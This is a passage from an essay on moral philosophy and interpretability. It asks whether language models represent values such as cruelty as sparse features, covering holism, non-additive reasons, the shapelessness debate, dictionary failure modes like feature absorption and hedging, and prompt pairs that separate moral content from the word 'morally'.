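Jonathan Dancy's holism about reasons raises a different difficulty. It is the view that a consideration that counts in favour of an act in one context may count for nothing, or count against it, in another. The opposing view, atomism, is that a reason keeps its direction wherever it occurs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) gives the example of a remark's funniness, which can be a reason to make the remark, a reason not to make it, or no reason at all. Nate Jackson's *Moral Particularism and the Role of Imaginary Cases* (2016) recounts two of Dancy's own examples. Having borrowed a book is normally a reason to return it, but not if the lender stole it. When a father has to take a pin out of his daughter's heel and can't do so painlessly, the pain doesn't count against his doing it.

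Holists distinguish reasons from the background conditions that affect them. A receptive audience enables a remark's humour to be a reason to make it, offensiveness can defeat that reason, and a gloomy mood that needs lifting can strengthen it. McDowell's account of courage has a similar structure. When a courageous person sees that the situation calls for standing firm, the reason to stand firm "silences" the danger, so that it no longer counts as even a weak reason to run.

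A researcher can't tell whether a model treats danger as outweighed or silenced just by looking at which features are active. If danger is outweighed, its feature still lowers the model's approval of standing firm, so switching the feature off should raise that approval. If danger is silenced, the feature may be just as active, because the story is still about a dangerous situation, but switching it off should make little difference.

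Holism is the view that reasons can change direction, which leaves open how often they do. Dancy also allows for default reasons. Pain, for example, is bad unless something about the situation explains why it isn't. If most considerations work this way, a feature's usual effect would be a good guide to its effect in new cases, and the exceptions might be few enough to study one by one.

Holism also doesn't rule out principles. Dancy, the leading moral particularist, uses holism to support his view that morality doesn't depend on principles. His critics, the generalists, reply that the way reasons vary may itself follow rules. In their example, being good is the same thing as being a non-malicious pleasure. Pleasure is then a reason in some contexts and not in others, as holism requires, but one short principle covers every case.

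Other critics treat the context as part of the reason. They hold that the whole reason, such as having borrowed a book from its rightful owner, counts the same way everywhere. But the whole reason may become so detailed that it seldom occurs twice. Dictionaries have the same problem, because a feature that includes enough context to have a constant effect may be active too rarely for training to find it.

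### The additive fallacy

Kagan (1988), in *The additive fallacy*, criticises a common way of arguing about which factors matter morally. In what Kagan calls a contrast argument, a philosopher describes two cases that differ in only one respect, such as whether someone kills a person or lets that person die. If the two seem equally bad, the philosopher infers that the difference between killing and letting die never matters. This inference assumes that the moral status of an act is a sum to which each factor contributes a fixed amount.

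In 1903, G. E. Moore warned against assuming that the value of a whole is the sum of the values of its parts. *The Significance of Value Additivity* illustrates this with good ingredients that make a disgusting dish, and with mediocre footballers who play well together and beat a team of brilliant individualists.

Pleasure is a good test case because it can make a kind act better and a cruel one worse. Suppose that we rate four acts as follows:

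| Act | Rating | Best additive prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Kind, with pleasure | +3 | +2.5 |
| Kind, without pleasure | +2 | +2.5 |
| Cruel, with pleasure | −3 | −2.5 |
| Cruel, without pleasure | −2 | −2.5 |

An additive model has a starting value, a weight for cruelty, and a weight w for pleasure that is the same for both kinds of act. In the ratings, pleasure adds 1 to a kind act and subtracts 1 from a cruel one. Once we choose the other two numbers as well as possible, the total squared error is

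$$\frac{(1-w)^2}{2} + \frac{(1+w)^2}{2} = 1 + w^2$$

The first term comes from the kind acts and the second from the cruel ones. The error is smallest when w is zero, so pleasure makes no difference in the best additive model, even though it changes the rating of every act.

The ratings also have no correlation with pleasure. A researcher who selected moral features by their correlation with ratings would therefore discard a pleasure feature, even if the model used it for every judgement. A different mixture of acts can give a worse result. If nine in ten acts are kind, and half of the kind acts and half of the cruel acts involve pleasure, the best weight on pleasure is +0.8. The model then rates cruelty with pleasure at −2.1 and cruelty without it at −2.9, so cruelty is rated less bad when the person enjoys it.

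One more feature repairs the fit. Let it be 1 when someone takes pleasure in cruelty and 0 otherwise. Then

$$\text{rating} = 2 - 4\,(\text{cruel}) + 1\,(\text{pleasure}) - 2\,(\text{pleasure in cruelty})$$

reproduces all four ratings. For cruelty with pleasure, for example, it gives 2 − 4 + 1 − 2 = −3. This isn't evidence for the formula, because four adjustable numbers can fit any four ratings. But it does show that the weight of one feature depends on which others are on the list. Pleasure had a weight of 0 before we added the new feature, and it now has a weight of +1.

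The same ratings also fit a formula without the extra feature, if we allow multiplication. A kind act counts as +1 and a cruel one as −1, and this value is multiplied by (2 + pleasure). Pleasure then always intensifies whatever value the act has. So the failure of addition doesn't establish Dancy's holism. The ratings are consistent with pleasure counting in favor of some acts and against others, but also with pleasure having a constant role in a rule that isn't a sum.

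A neural network could handle the example either way. If one layer's activations represent cruelty and pleasure separately, each with a strength of 0 or 1, a unit in a later layer can compute max(0, cruelty + pleasure − 1), which is 1 only when both are present. A dictionary trained on the earlier layer might list cruelty and pleasure, and one trained on the later layer might also list pleasure in cruelty. Both could be accurate, but adding up the effects of the first dictionary's features would give the wrong verdict. Researchers can measure how far models' judgements of dilemmas decompose into separate effects that add up.

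The cost of repairing an additive model grows with the number of basic features. With n of them, there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and 2ⁿ − n − 1 combinations of two or more:

| Basic features | Pairs | Triples | All combinations of two or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 120 | 1,013 |
| 20 | 190 | 1,140 | 1,048,555 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 161,700 | about 1.3 × 10³⁰ |

A dictionary of 131,000 features, the size Yu and colleagues used for Llama, has room for every pair of 100 basic features but not for every triple, and no dictionary could hold all the combinations. However, a combination needs its own feature only if the considerations in it interact, and most probably don't. For example, whether a thief is left-handed seldom changes the significance of anything else. The table therefore gives an upper limit on the number of features needed, and the actual number depends on how much of morality resembles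 the pleasure example.

If a great deal of it does, values can't be sparse in the *short list* sense. They could still be sparse in the *few at once* sense, because pleasure in cruelty is rarer than either pleasure or cruelty, and a dictionary could have many such features with only one or two active on a given sentence. They could also be sparse in the *few causes* sense, if a single combined feature determines the verdict.

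Kagan's criticism of contrast arguments also applies to a standard method in interpretability research, which subtracts the average activation on harmless stories from the average on cruel ones, or compares pairs of texts that differ only in moral content. Such comparisons are still the best way to exclude irrelevant topics. But if every story is set in a kitchen, the comparison shows only what cruelty adds to the activations in that setting. A researcher has to repeat it with stories set in a prison or an operating theatre to find out whether cruelty adds the same thing there.

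### The argument from patterns

In *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000), Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith object that if considerations can interact in endless ways, it is puzzling that anyone ever learns what "cruel" means. They begin with how moral judgements respond to facts. We hear that someone broke a promise and judge the act wrong. We change our minds when we learn that breaking it was necessary to save a life, then return to our first judgement when we find out that many more people died as a result.

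*Shapelessness and predication supervenience* (Tsu, 2012) sets out an objection to this view from Jackson, Pettit and Smith. People can learn a word from only a limited number of cases, yet they go on to apply it to new ones. Jackson, Pettit and Smith think the best explanation is that learners have picked up on something the cases have in common. This common element can be very complicated, and it can be a disjunction. Perhaps every game has feature A, feature B or feature C, although no single feature belongs to all games. They add that moral words apply to acts because of what the acts are like, and that if right acts followed no pattern at the non-moral level, it would be incredible that we apply "right" to them so consistently.

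Particularists and their allies have several answers. Jay Garfield objects that people could learn only a fairly short and clear pattern, and Tsu adds that hardly anyone has offered a convincing one even for "game". Dancy cites experiments by the psychologist Eleanor Rosch, which suggest that we learn concepts from typical examples. People recognise a robin as a bird faster than they recognise a penguin as one, which would be odd if they were checking both for the same common property. John Horty's work on default reasoning suggests that competence consists in knowing rules of thumb, such as that birds fly, and when those rules fail.

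McDowell answers that a moral concept gets its unity from the people who use it. They share a way of life, and with it a sense of what matters and which things are alike. Tsu gives the example of an elderly man in colourful costume dancing in front of his aged parents. Someone brought up in Chinese culture would see filial piety in the dance, while an outsider could watch it many times and still not see the point.

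Tsu argues that people can also use a word consistently when the things it names share no underlying nature. We call both jadeite and nephrite "jade", although they differ in structure and chemical composition. The property of being either jadeite or nephrite would cover all jade, but a property constructed this way is trivial. Similarly, "either stealing or killing" wouldn't count as a discovery about what makes acts wrong.

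These replies show that people could learn "cruel" even if no non-moral property belonged to all cruel acts and to nothing else. But they are less of a problem for dictionary methods than for Jackson, Pettit and Smith, because prototypes and defaults are patterns too. A direction is well suited to representing a prototype such as "bird", since the activation along it can be larger for a robin than for a penguin. A feature's usual effect can represent a default, and further features can represent the exceptions. Even McDowell's way of life affects what people write, and a model could learn from that writing which acts people group together.

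### Patterns that nobody can state

Garfield's objection assumes that a learnable pattern must be short. Connectionists, who model the mind with neural networks, have good reason to reject this assumption. A network learns through small adjustments to many connections, and it can learn to sort new cases well without containing any rule its builders could read off. Paul Churchland argued in the 1990s that moral knowledge also works this way. On his account, people learn moral prototypes from examples, and these prototypes correspond to regions in a space of neural activity. He thought knowing how to behave was more like recognising faces than applying a code of law.

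This seems to support particularism, and Dancy has suggested that neural networks could help explain how we classify situations without principles. Marcello Guarini disputes this in *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition*, which discusses simple recurrent networks (networks that process their input in sequence) trained to classify moral cases. His argument relies on the idea of a surveyable standard, one of limited length and complexity. He treats short statements about what counts for or against an act as attempts to describe the dimensions along which cases resemble one another. A network might have no complete rule for cruelty and still arrange cases of it along dimensions that we can partly describe. A dictionary would then be useful, even though its labels would be incomplete.

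The connectionist response therefore weakens both sides. It removes Garfield's reason for thinking a pattern must be short, which helps Jackson, Pettit and Smith. But the pattern it offers may be useless as a moral principle, and particularists mainly oppose principles.

Large language models apply moral words to new situations using a finite number of weights, so some finite procedure must produce their answers. This doesn't prove that cruel acts share a non-moral pattern. McDowell borrows an example from Wittgenstein of someone who continues the series 2, 4, 6, 8 correctly up to 1,000 and then writes 1,004, 1,008. Any finite run of correct answers is compatible with later mistakes. Likewise, a model that classifies ten thousand cases well may have learned something that matches our concept of cruelty only on cases like those.

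The acts that people call cruel also differ from the acts that are cruel. The shapelessness thesis is about acts that are cruel, but a model learns mainly from talk about acts that people call cruel. Generations of writers saw no cruelty in practices that now horrify us, and a model could learn a regular pattern in how they used the word even if real cruelty has none.

### Shapeless in whose terms?

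A dictionary might contain a feature for cruelty even if the shapelessness thesis is true and cruel acts have nothing in common that we could specify without moral language. Roberts (2011), in *Shapelessness and the Thick*, stresses that on McDowell's view cruel acts do have something evaluative in common. Nothing prevents a model's features from being evaluative too. Training favours useful features, and recognising cruelty is useful for predicting what people will write about an act.

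Shapelessness would make cruelty hard for a model to detect, and the calculation might take many layers and involve thousands of exceptions. But the model could still store the result as a single direction, as the linear representation hypothesis allows. A dictionary for an early layer might therefore contain features for needles, crying and laughter, while one for a later layer might also contain a feature for cruelty.

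Some such direction is almost guaranteed for the word "cruel". A language model typically scores each possible next token by taking the dot product of its final activation with a direction for that token. If the model can produce "cruel" appropriately, its final activation must extend along the direction for "cruel" in the right contexts. But a direction for producing a word isn't necessarily a representation of what the word describes.

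Shapelessness counts against trying to build cruelty from a fixed list of descriptive features, because the thesis would be false if such a list worked in every possible case. It also counts against explaining a cruelty feature by listing the topics on which it is active. A label such as "physical pain, animals, humiliation" might fit the strongest examples but fail on the forgotten party invitation.

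Evidence that a feature combines description with a separate evaluation is harder to specify. One could remove the good–bad direction from a model's activations and see whether a new probe can still tell cruel acts from painful but kind ones. On Hare's view it should, because the description alone determines which acts are cruel. Daniel Elstein and Thomas Hurka have proposed a view on which the probe should do worse. They analyse "just", for instance, as meaning good because of certain properties something has as a distribution, without specifying which ones. One then has to judge what makes distributions good to know which are just.

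If the probe still worked after removing a general good–bad direction, that wouldn't show that Hare is right. Roberts argues that people who think thick concepts can't be broken into parts must also deny that the evaluation in them is a thin one. On this view, to call an act tactful is already to evaluate it, and not merely a way of calling it good. The probe could then still work because the evaluation in "cruel" remained intact, an explanation Hare would reject.

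A more direct test would compare two descriptions of the same feature. For the first, people would describe the passages that activate it most, in as much detail as they liked but without moral vocabulary. The second would be the single word "cruelty". New readers would then predict from each description which unseen passages activate the feature, including some about surgery, teasing and neglect. If the detailed description led to equally accurate predictions, the feature would have a non-evaluative pattern that people can state. If "cruelty" led to more accurate predictions, the result would fit McDowell's view, though a pattern too long for anyone to write down would produce the same result.

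## What a sparsity penalty does to broad, nested and continuous concepts

A dictionary trained on a model's activations could lack a cruelty feature even if the model has a single clean direction for cruelty. The loss rewards accurate, sparse reconstruction, whether or not the features match the concepts that the model uses. This may affect values more than concepts like bridges or alphabets, because values are broad, they nest (cruelty to animals is a kind of cruelty), and they come in degrees.

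### Splitting

Suppose a model represents cruelty by a direction p. Texts about cruelty to animals add a direction a, texts about cruelty to prisoners add b, and every text about cruelty is one kind or the other. All three directions have length one and are at right angles to each other, so the activation is either p + a or p + b. What the dictionary learns depends on how many features it has available for cruelty. This example adapts one about pets, dogs and cats from Peng and colleagues.

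| Features available | Directions, before scaling to length one | Is one feature active on all cruelty? | Total strength per text | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | p + a/2 + b/2 | yes | 1.22 | 0.5 |
| 2 | p + a, p + b | no | 1.41 | 0 |
| 3 | p, a, b | yes | 2 | 0 |

With one feature, the dictionary represents something close to cruelty in general. With two, it can reconstruct both kinds of text exactly, but it loses the general feature, an effect called feature splitting. A third feature could restore the general one, but in this example it would raise the penalty without reducing the error, so training would not favor it.

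Both narrow features now include p as a component, but neither represents cruelty on its own. A model with one general concept can therefore look as if it had only narrow ones, so counting value features is a poor test of *short list*. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding that when researchers double a dictionary's size, only about a third of the features in the larger one represent new concepts. The rest mostly describe concepts from the smaller dictionary more sparsely.

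### Absorption

Splitting at least leaves features with accurate labels. Absorption is harder to notice because the general feature remains but no longer activates on some of the cases it should cover.

Let p again be cruelty, and let c be the extra content of cruelty to animals, with length one and at right angles to p. A text about someone kicking a dog has the activation p + c. A dictionary with the features p and c reconstructs it with both active at strength 1, so the penalty on summed activation is 2. A dictionary with the features p and (p + c)/√2 needs only (p + c)/√2, at strength √2, so the penalty is about 1.41. Both dictionaries reconstruct the activation perfectly, but the one with the lower penalty leaves the cruelty feature p inactive on this text.

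An ordinary encoder can easily produce this pattern. If its weights for the cruelty feature are p − c, the feature's strength is 1 on other cruel texts and 0 on this one, but its decoder direction is still exactly p. A researcher who looked for features by comparing their decoder directions with an average cruelty direction, as Yu and colleagues did for the moral foundations, would find a perfect match and miss the gap.

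The penalty keeps falling as the animal feature takes over more of the cruelty component, until absorption is complete. If the feature takes over half of that component, the total strength is 0.5 + 1.12 = 1.62, which lies between the two values above. *C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that this holds in general for a parent concept and a special feature, provided the reconstruction stays equally good. A TopK dictionary has no such penalty, but full absorption still frees one of its K places for another feature.

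Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, discovered the effect in features for spelling. A dictionary for the small model Gemma-2-2B had a feature that was active on words beginning with S but not on "short", where a separate feature for that word was active instead. The "short" feature's direction was only about a fifth as similar to a probe for initial S as the main feature's was, but the feature was about five times as strong on that word, so it contributed about as much of the probe's direction. Switching off the "short" feature greatly weakened the model's preference for the right letter. When the researchers first removed the probe's direction from the feature, switching it off no longer had a significant effect. The "short" feature therefore carried the information that the word begins with S.

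Researchers found absorption in every dictionary they tested, including hundreds that others had published. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports average absorption rates of up to about 0.35 in a broad comparison, with higher rates in larger and sparser dictionaries. It also points out that these rates compare features with probes trained on labels, not with the model's own units. If the model handles "short" separately, a dictionary that does the same describes the model correctly, even though it doesn't match our list of concepts.

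Absorption of a cruelty feature could easily be mistaken for shapelessness. A feature that is active on torture and teasing but not on a kicked dog seems to follow no pattern, though the model may represent all three acts with the same p. Absorption could also be mistaken for the silencing McDowell describes, because switching off the cruelty feature wouldn't change the model's verdict on the dog. To rule out absorption, a researcher could use the method from the spelling experiment. They would find texts on which a cruelty probe responds but the cruelty feature doesn't, see which other features are active, and remove the probe's direction from those features before switching them off.

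Combining concepts can also reduce the number of active features when neither concept contains the other. Bussmann and colleagues give the example of a "red triangle" feature, which replaces separate activations of "red" and "triangle". A dictionary might likewise learn a feature for pleasure in cruelty just because the two often occur together in stories about villains. Such a feature might only reflect the lower penalty for activating one feature instead of two, so it wouldn't show that the model judges pleasure differently when it accompanies cruelty.

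### Merging concepts that occur together

A dictionary that is too small has the opposite problem. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, show that a feature tends to pick up part of any correlated concept that has no feature of its own. The reconstruction error causes this "hedging", so removing the sparsity penalty doesn't fix it.

Suppose that 30% of texts involve harm without blame, another 10% involve both, and blame never occurs alone. The dictionary has room for one feature. If its direction is pure harm, it leaves out all blame, and the average squared error is 0.1. The best direction is about 0.96 parts harm and 0.29 parts blame, which lowers the error to 0.07. The feature now describes the texts that involve only harm slightly less accurately, but it describes those that involve both more accurately. Steering a model with this "harm" feature would also add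 some blame.

When two concepts tend to exclude each other, a feature for one includes a negative component of the other. A kindness feature could then point away from cruelty even if the model represents the two at right angles. A small dictionary could therefore learn similar directions for compatible values and opposite directions for conflicting ones, which would look like Schwartz's circle.

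To measure hedging in real models, Chanin and colleagues added 64 features to trained dictionaries and continued training. If the old features had been carrying parts of concepts that the new features took over, the old features' directions should shift along the new ones. They shifted more than chance would predict at every dictionary size tested, from 128 to 65,536 features, and by far the most at 4,096 and below. Since even very large dictionaries miss concepts, some hedging is probably normal. Making a dictionary smaller to avoid absorption would tend to replace absorption with hedging.

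### Too few or too many active features

A large enough dictionary can still merge concepts if its L0 is wrong. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, whose blended dictionary had a lower error than the correct one, also show that training moves a dictionary away from the correct features even when it starts with them. Their artificial example had five concepts, with two present on average, and they set the dictionary's L0 to 1.8. One concept was correlated with the other four, and training mixed some of it into each of their features.

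Setting L0 too low does more damage than setting it too high. When L0 was too low, every feature was wrong, while a dictionary with too high an L0 still learned many correctly. A dictionary that started with too high an L0 also recovered when the researchers lowered it during training, but one that started too low never fully recovered.

In Gemma-2-2B and a small Llama model, the best results on more than 100 classification tasks came at an L0 of around 200. Many of the dictionaries on Neuronpedia, a public collection, have an L0 below 100. In *A is for Absorption*, the features for initial letters were cleanest at an L0 of 25 to 50 in the earlier layers of Gemma-2-2B and 50 to 100 in the later ones. The two studies used different dictionaries, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that no single L0 is best for every concept. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso themselves suspect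 that an L0 of 750 was too high for some features and too low for others. An L0 that works well on tasks about letters or news topics may therefore be wrong for fairness.

A low L0 also makes steering unreliable. Steering with a feature that mixes many correlated concepts can push a model into combinations that didn't occur in its training, and the negative of a concept may not mean anything. So if steering towards fairness produces strange text, that doesn't show that the model lacks a usable fairness direction.

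### Values spread along a curve

Splitting, absorption and merging all concern concepts that correspond to single directions. A concept that comes in degrees or kinds may instead occupy a curve or surface in activation space, which researchers call a manifold. For example, wrongs might lie on a curve from a rude remark through theft and assault to massacre, with the direction of the activation changing gradually as the wrongs get worse.

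*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways a dictionary can represent such a curve. In *capture*, a small fixed group of features is active along the whole curve, and the proportions of their activations give the position on it. In *shattering*, different features cover different stretches, say one for insults and another for assaults. In *dilution*, many features cover overlapping stretches, and no small group accounts for the whole curve. All three can reconstruct the activations well, but only capture would give a researcher a compact description of how bad a wrong is.

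The researchers trained dictionaries of five designs on a middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B and kept those that explained more than 85% of the variance. For each manifold, they picked features one at a time to see how many it took to rebuild the curve. The reconstruction quality levelled off only after they had added far more features than the curve had dimensions, so the dictionaries were in the dilution regime. On calendar years, for example, some features tracked the decade, while others were active on years with the same last digit.

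If the severity of wrongs has this structure, a feature labelled "assault" may cover only one stretch of the scale, and steering with it could push the activation off the curve. Moving activations along the curve works better. When the researchers moved them from the average for Wednesday to the average for Thursday, the model's predictions changed smoothly.

The features belonging to a curve are also hard to find by comparing directions, because features for neighbouring stretches may point in different directions. Grouping features by whether they tend to be active together or exclude each other worked better. This method recovered separate groups for temperature, colour and political bias, which is the concept in the paper closest to a value. It also found an unexpected group for measurement uncertainty in science.

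Like the value circle, such a curve can also come from separate features. Peng and colleagues show that features can produce a curve when their activity is correlated, even if their directions are unrelated. They rebuild the curves for dates and colours from small sets of features.

Even on a straight scale, a concept can be hard to capture with one feature. Suppose that a model places cowardice at −1, courage at 0 and rashness at 1. A standard feature is active on one side of a threshold, so no single feature can be active on courage alone. Two can mark it jointly if one is active above −0.5 and the other below 0.5. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove the general rule in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*. One standard feature can pick out a concept only if the convex hull of its examples (the smallest region without dents or holes that contains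 them all) doesn't touch the convex hull of everything else. Several features that must all be active can pick it out under a weaker condition, that the concept's convex hull contains no examples of anything else. "Failing at courage" doesn't meet even that condition, because it includes both ends of the scale and courage lies between them. These conditions determine which features could exist, but training won't necessarily find them.

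### The case for larger dictionaries

Peng and colleagues argue that many of these faults are temporary. They assume that activations are sums of a few basic concepts, which they call atoms. They then prove that larger dictionaries recover more of the atoms, beginning with the most common. An atom is guaranteed to be recovered once it occurs often enough compared with the combined frequency of all the atoms that don't fit in the dictionary. The proof assumes that the dictionary uses the right number of active features and that no two atoms occur only together. They also extend the result to parents and children, with the parent's feature active whenever any of its children is active.

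This differs from the absorption example, where the dictionary with the lower penalty left the general feature inactive, because cruelty and its special content always had the same strength there. Suppose instead that their strengths vary, and that a text describes mild cruelty but says a great deal about the animal, giving p + 3c. The best available reconstruction has a squared error of 2 with the features p and (p + c)/√2, but is exact with p and c. If the dictionary can keep two features active, it does better by representing cruelty and the animal content separately.

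The proof in *C2R* that penalties favour absorption compares only dictionaries that rebuild the input equally well, which here requires the two strengths to stay in a fixed ratio. Cruelty comes in degrees, and this may therefore help dictionaries isolate it, even though it looked like a difficulty. It helps less when the penalty is on total strength. For 3p + c, the absorbing dictionary still rebuilds the input exactly, and its penalty is 3.41 instead of 4, although the cruelty feature remains active at a strength of 2.

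To test the theory, Peng and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one list of numbers. About 70% of the directions in the dictionaries with 4,096 features had close matches in every larger dictionary. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their directions. For principal components, the median share was 1%. This much agreement between dictionaries would be surprising if their features were mostly accidents of size or training data.

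The theory also predicts that a general feature can disappear as a dictionary grows and later return. The feature for the initial letter A did this in one of the models. In a dictionary of 512 features, it was active on at least 88% of the words beginning with "ab", "ap" or "as". With 2,048 features, it was active on only 24% to 39%, and with 131,072, on at least 93%. The dip vanished when the smaller dictionaries could keep as many features active as the largest, so the cause may have been too low an L0 rather than the dictionary's size.

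That could also explain why other researchers find more absorption in larger dictionaries. Peng and colleagues raised the number of active features from 32 to 128 as their dictionaries grew, whereas many comparisons keep that number fixed. But they studied embedding models and name the internal activations of language models as a next step. A chatbot's activation at one word is also used to predict the next word, so it may combine concepts differently.

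### Designs that build in a hierarchy

Other researchers change the training objective instead of relying on size. The best-known design is the Matryoshka autoencoder, named after Russian nesting dolls. Bussmann and colleagues divided a dictionary of 65,536 features into five levels. The first 2,048 features must rebuild the activation by themselves, as must the first 6,144, and so on up to the full dictionary.

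Suppose that the first level contains p and that the feature for cruelty to animals comes later. On the text about the dog, the first level has a squared error of 2 if p is inactive and 1 if it is active, so training favors keeping p active. In Gemma-2-2B, with an L0 of 40, the absorption rate for initial letters was 0.49 with a BatchTopK dictionary and 0.05 with a nested one. Nesting also reduced the number of features per letter from three to one. The nested dictionary's reconstruction explained slightly less of the variance (70% instead of 72%), and training took about 50% longer.

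But the first level is itself a small dictionary, so it merges concepts. If 20% of texts involve other cruelty and 5% involve cruelty to animals, the best single direction is 0.97p + 0.23c, so the general feature contains some animal content. Chanin and colleagues confirmed that hedging is worse in nested dictionaries. Weighting the levels differently improved the balance between hedging and absorption but eliminated neither. Nesting also protects against absorption only if cruelty enters at an earlier level than its special cases. Moral concepts are rarer than grammar or punctuation, so they may not get into the first few thousand features.

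*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) assigns features to parents and allows a child to be active only when its parent is. It also explains why a hierarchy is hard to find afterwards. In one dictionary, a feature for times of day was faintly active whenever a feature for "Republican" and "Democrat" was, so a test of joint activity classified politics as a kind of time. A feature that was active on 20% of tokens passed as the parent of nearly anything. A dense good–bad feature would likewise pass as the parent of every value. *Tree SAE* therefore also requires the directions of both parent and child to point towards the child's concept.

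On GPT-2 small, their dictionaries were about as good as Matryoshka ones at avoiding absorption. They also reconstructed activations better and contained more genuine parent–child pairs, but many of their features were never active. Another drawback for values is that a tree gives each feature only one parent. Filial piety, which *Moral Molecules* treats as a compound of family and deference, would have to go under either family or deference.

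*C2R*, short for cross-sample consistency regularisation, adds a penalty that looks at many texts together. For each feature, it takes the square root of the sum of its squared strengths across a batch. Suppose that a batch has 20 texts about other cruelty and 5 about cruelty to animals:

| Features | Summed strength | Sum of the square roots |
|---|---|---|
| p and c | 25 + 5 = 30 | √25 + √5 = 7.24 |
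| p and (p + c)/√2, with absorption | 20 + 7.07 = 27.07 | √20 + √10 = 7.63 |

In this example, the ordinary penalty favours absorption and the new one favours separate features. But if 20 of the 25 texts were about animals, the new one would favour absorption too. Jin and colleagues' guarantee holds under a condition that was met by 88.1% of the absorbed pairs they checked. Their method reduced absorption without making reconstruction worse. Matryoshka dictionaries reduced absorption further but lost some accuracy.

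The new penalty applies only to features with similar directions, and it also pushes those directions apart. That makes sense for duplicates, but some distinct values may be close together in the model. Loyalty and authority nearly coincided in all the models that Yu and colleagues studied. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that the method may suppress distinct features whose directions are moderately similar, so a dictionary trained this way could merge loyalty and authority or make them look more separate than they are.

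### Which of these results concern values

Almost none of this evidence comes from moral concepts. Researchers prefer to study initial letters because it is easy to agree on which words begin with S, and there is no comparable set of correct labels for cruelty.

| Result | Concepts in the tests | Closest to a value |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption | initial letters, female names | none |
| Merging and wrong L0 | artificial concepts, general classification tasks | none singled out |
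| Dilution of manifolds | days, years, colours, temperature | political bias |
| Recovery of parents and children | letter prefixes, places, species | none |
| Nested dictionaries | initial letters, professions, languages, news | sentiment |
| Tree-structured dictionaries | initial letters, times of day, company names | none |
| Consistency regularisation | initial letters, attributes such as continent and gender | none |
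| Conditions for a single feature | image classes, Yelp reviews | star ratings |

The same arithmetic should apply to any concept with this structure, and there is some evidence that moral concepts have it. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* reports that directions for different moral foundations have an average cosine similarity of about 0.26 in the middle layers, compared with 0.013 for a matched set of non-moral concepts. If the similarity comes from one shared moral component, each foundation is a parent concept plus something of its own, just as cruelty to animals is cruelty plus a specific victim. When the study clustered the activations without labels, the clusters hardly matched the foundations (0.03 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match), and the shared moral component dominated instead. The test didn't use a dictionary, but it shows that a method without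 labels can miss foundations that a probe can read.

None of these papers tries a nested, tree-structured or consistency-regularised dictionary on moral concepts. Liga and colleagues trained plain TopK dictionaries to study moral content, with eight times as many features as the activation has dimensions. For Llama-3.2-1B, that is about 16,000 features, well below the 65,536 or more at which Peng and colleagues recovered parents and children best. A patchy or missing cruelty feature in such a dictionary would be unsurprising even if the model had a good direction for cruelty.

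## Do the features respond to moral content or to the word "morally"?

A feature that researchers label "moral" may respond to something else. For example, a model might continue the prompt "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally" with "justified" or "wrong". The prompt is about a moral matter, calls for a judgement of someone's conduct, and contains the word "morally". If a feature is active on this prompt but not on a sentence about the weather, any of these three properties could be the reason.

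Liga and colleagues designed prompts that separate the effect of moral content from that of the word "morally". Features that had seemed to track moral content responded mostly to the word. The models also used the same components to produce moral verdicts as to produce verdicts on manners, prudence and garden hedges, although they represented which kind of standard applied.

### Moral rules and other rules

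Psychologists have long disagreed about whether moral judgement is a separate ability. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction*, Jean Piaget and Lawrence Kohlberg thought that young children see all rules alike, as things adults impose. Starting in the 1970s, Elliot Turiel tested this by telling children about acts such as hitting another child or wearing pyjamas to school. He asked whether each act was wrong, and whether it would still be wrong at another school or if the principal said there was no rule against it. By the age of four, most children said that hitting was wrong everywhere, whatever the rules, because it hurt someone, but that wearing pyjamas was wrong only where a rule forbade it.

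Turiel concluded that morality, which concerns harm, justice and rights, is a separate domain from convention. Richard Shweder and Jonathan Haidt objected that people in non-Western cultures treat a much wider range of acts as moral. Sackris's *Dissolving the Moral-Conventional Distinction* surveys later work that has led many researchers to conclude that moral judgement is neither a distinctive kind of judgement nor the result of one identifiable process.

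Whichever side is right about people, breaches of convention are a useful control in research on models. Yu and colleagues compared their moral vignettes with them because a feature that is active for both the hitting and pyjamas examples may track rule-breaking in general. The children in Turiel's experiments called both acts wrong and distinguished between them only when asked further questions, so a verdict alone may not show which kind of rule was broken.

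### Pairs that differ in one respect

Liga and colleagues wrote pairs of short phrases that differ in one to three tokens, with one phrase better than the other by a particular standard.

| Kind of pair | Better version | Worse version |
|---|---|---|
| Moral | comforting a crying child | mocking a crying child |
| Prudential | inspecting the tent before a camping trip | forgetting the tent |
| Etiquette | greeting the host at a party | avoiding the host |
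| Aesthetic | trimming the hedges of a mansion | hacking the hedges |
| Epistemic | verifying a surprising statistic before citing it | trusting the statistic |
| Descriptive | a harvest after steady rain | a harvest after severe drought |

In the descriptive pairs, nobody's conduct is being judged. The moral pairs and the four kinds of pairs about other norms use the same sentence templates, so a difference between them is less likely to be due to form.

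Five annotators rated 242 pairs without knowing what each pair was for. They said which version was better and how much each of the five standards accounted for the difference. Of these pairs, 227 met a rule the researchers had set beforehand: 80 moral pairs, 107 about other norms and 40 descriptive ones. On a scale from 0 to 3, the annotators gave the moral pairs an average moral rating of 2.8 and the pairs about other norms 0.2. These ratings from five lay annotators establish that people notice the intended contrast, but not that it matches any particular theory of morality.

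Each phrase appeared once followed by "is morally" and once followed only by "is". Every prompt began with the same two sentences, one calling a sunny day good and the other calling a flat tyre bad, so that the models would tend to continue with a verdict with or without "morally". The researchers scored each prompt by adding up the probabilities of 14 positive next words, such as "acceptable", and subtracting those of 14 negative ones, such as "wrong". The difference between the scores of the better and worse versions measures how strongly a model favours the better one.

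The three explanations of a "moral" component then lead to different predictions about where it should matter:

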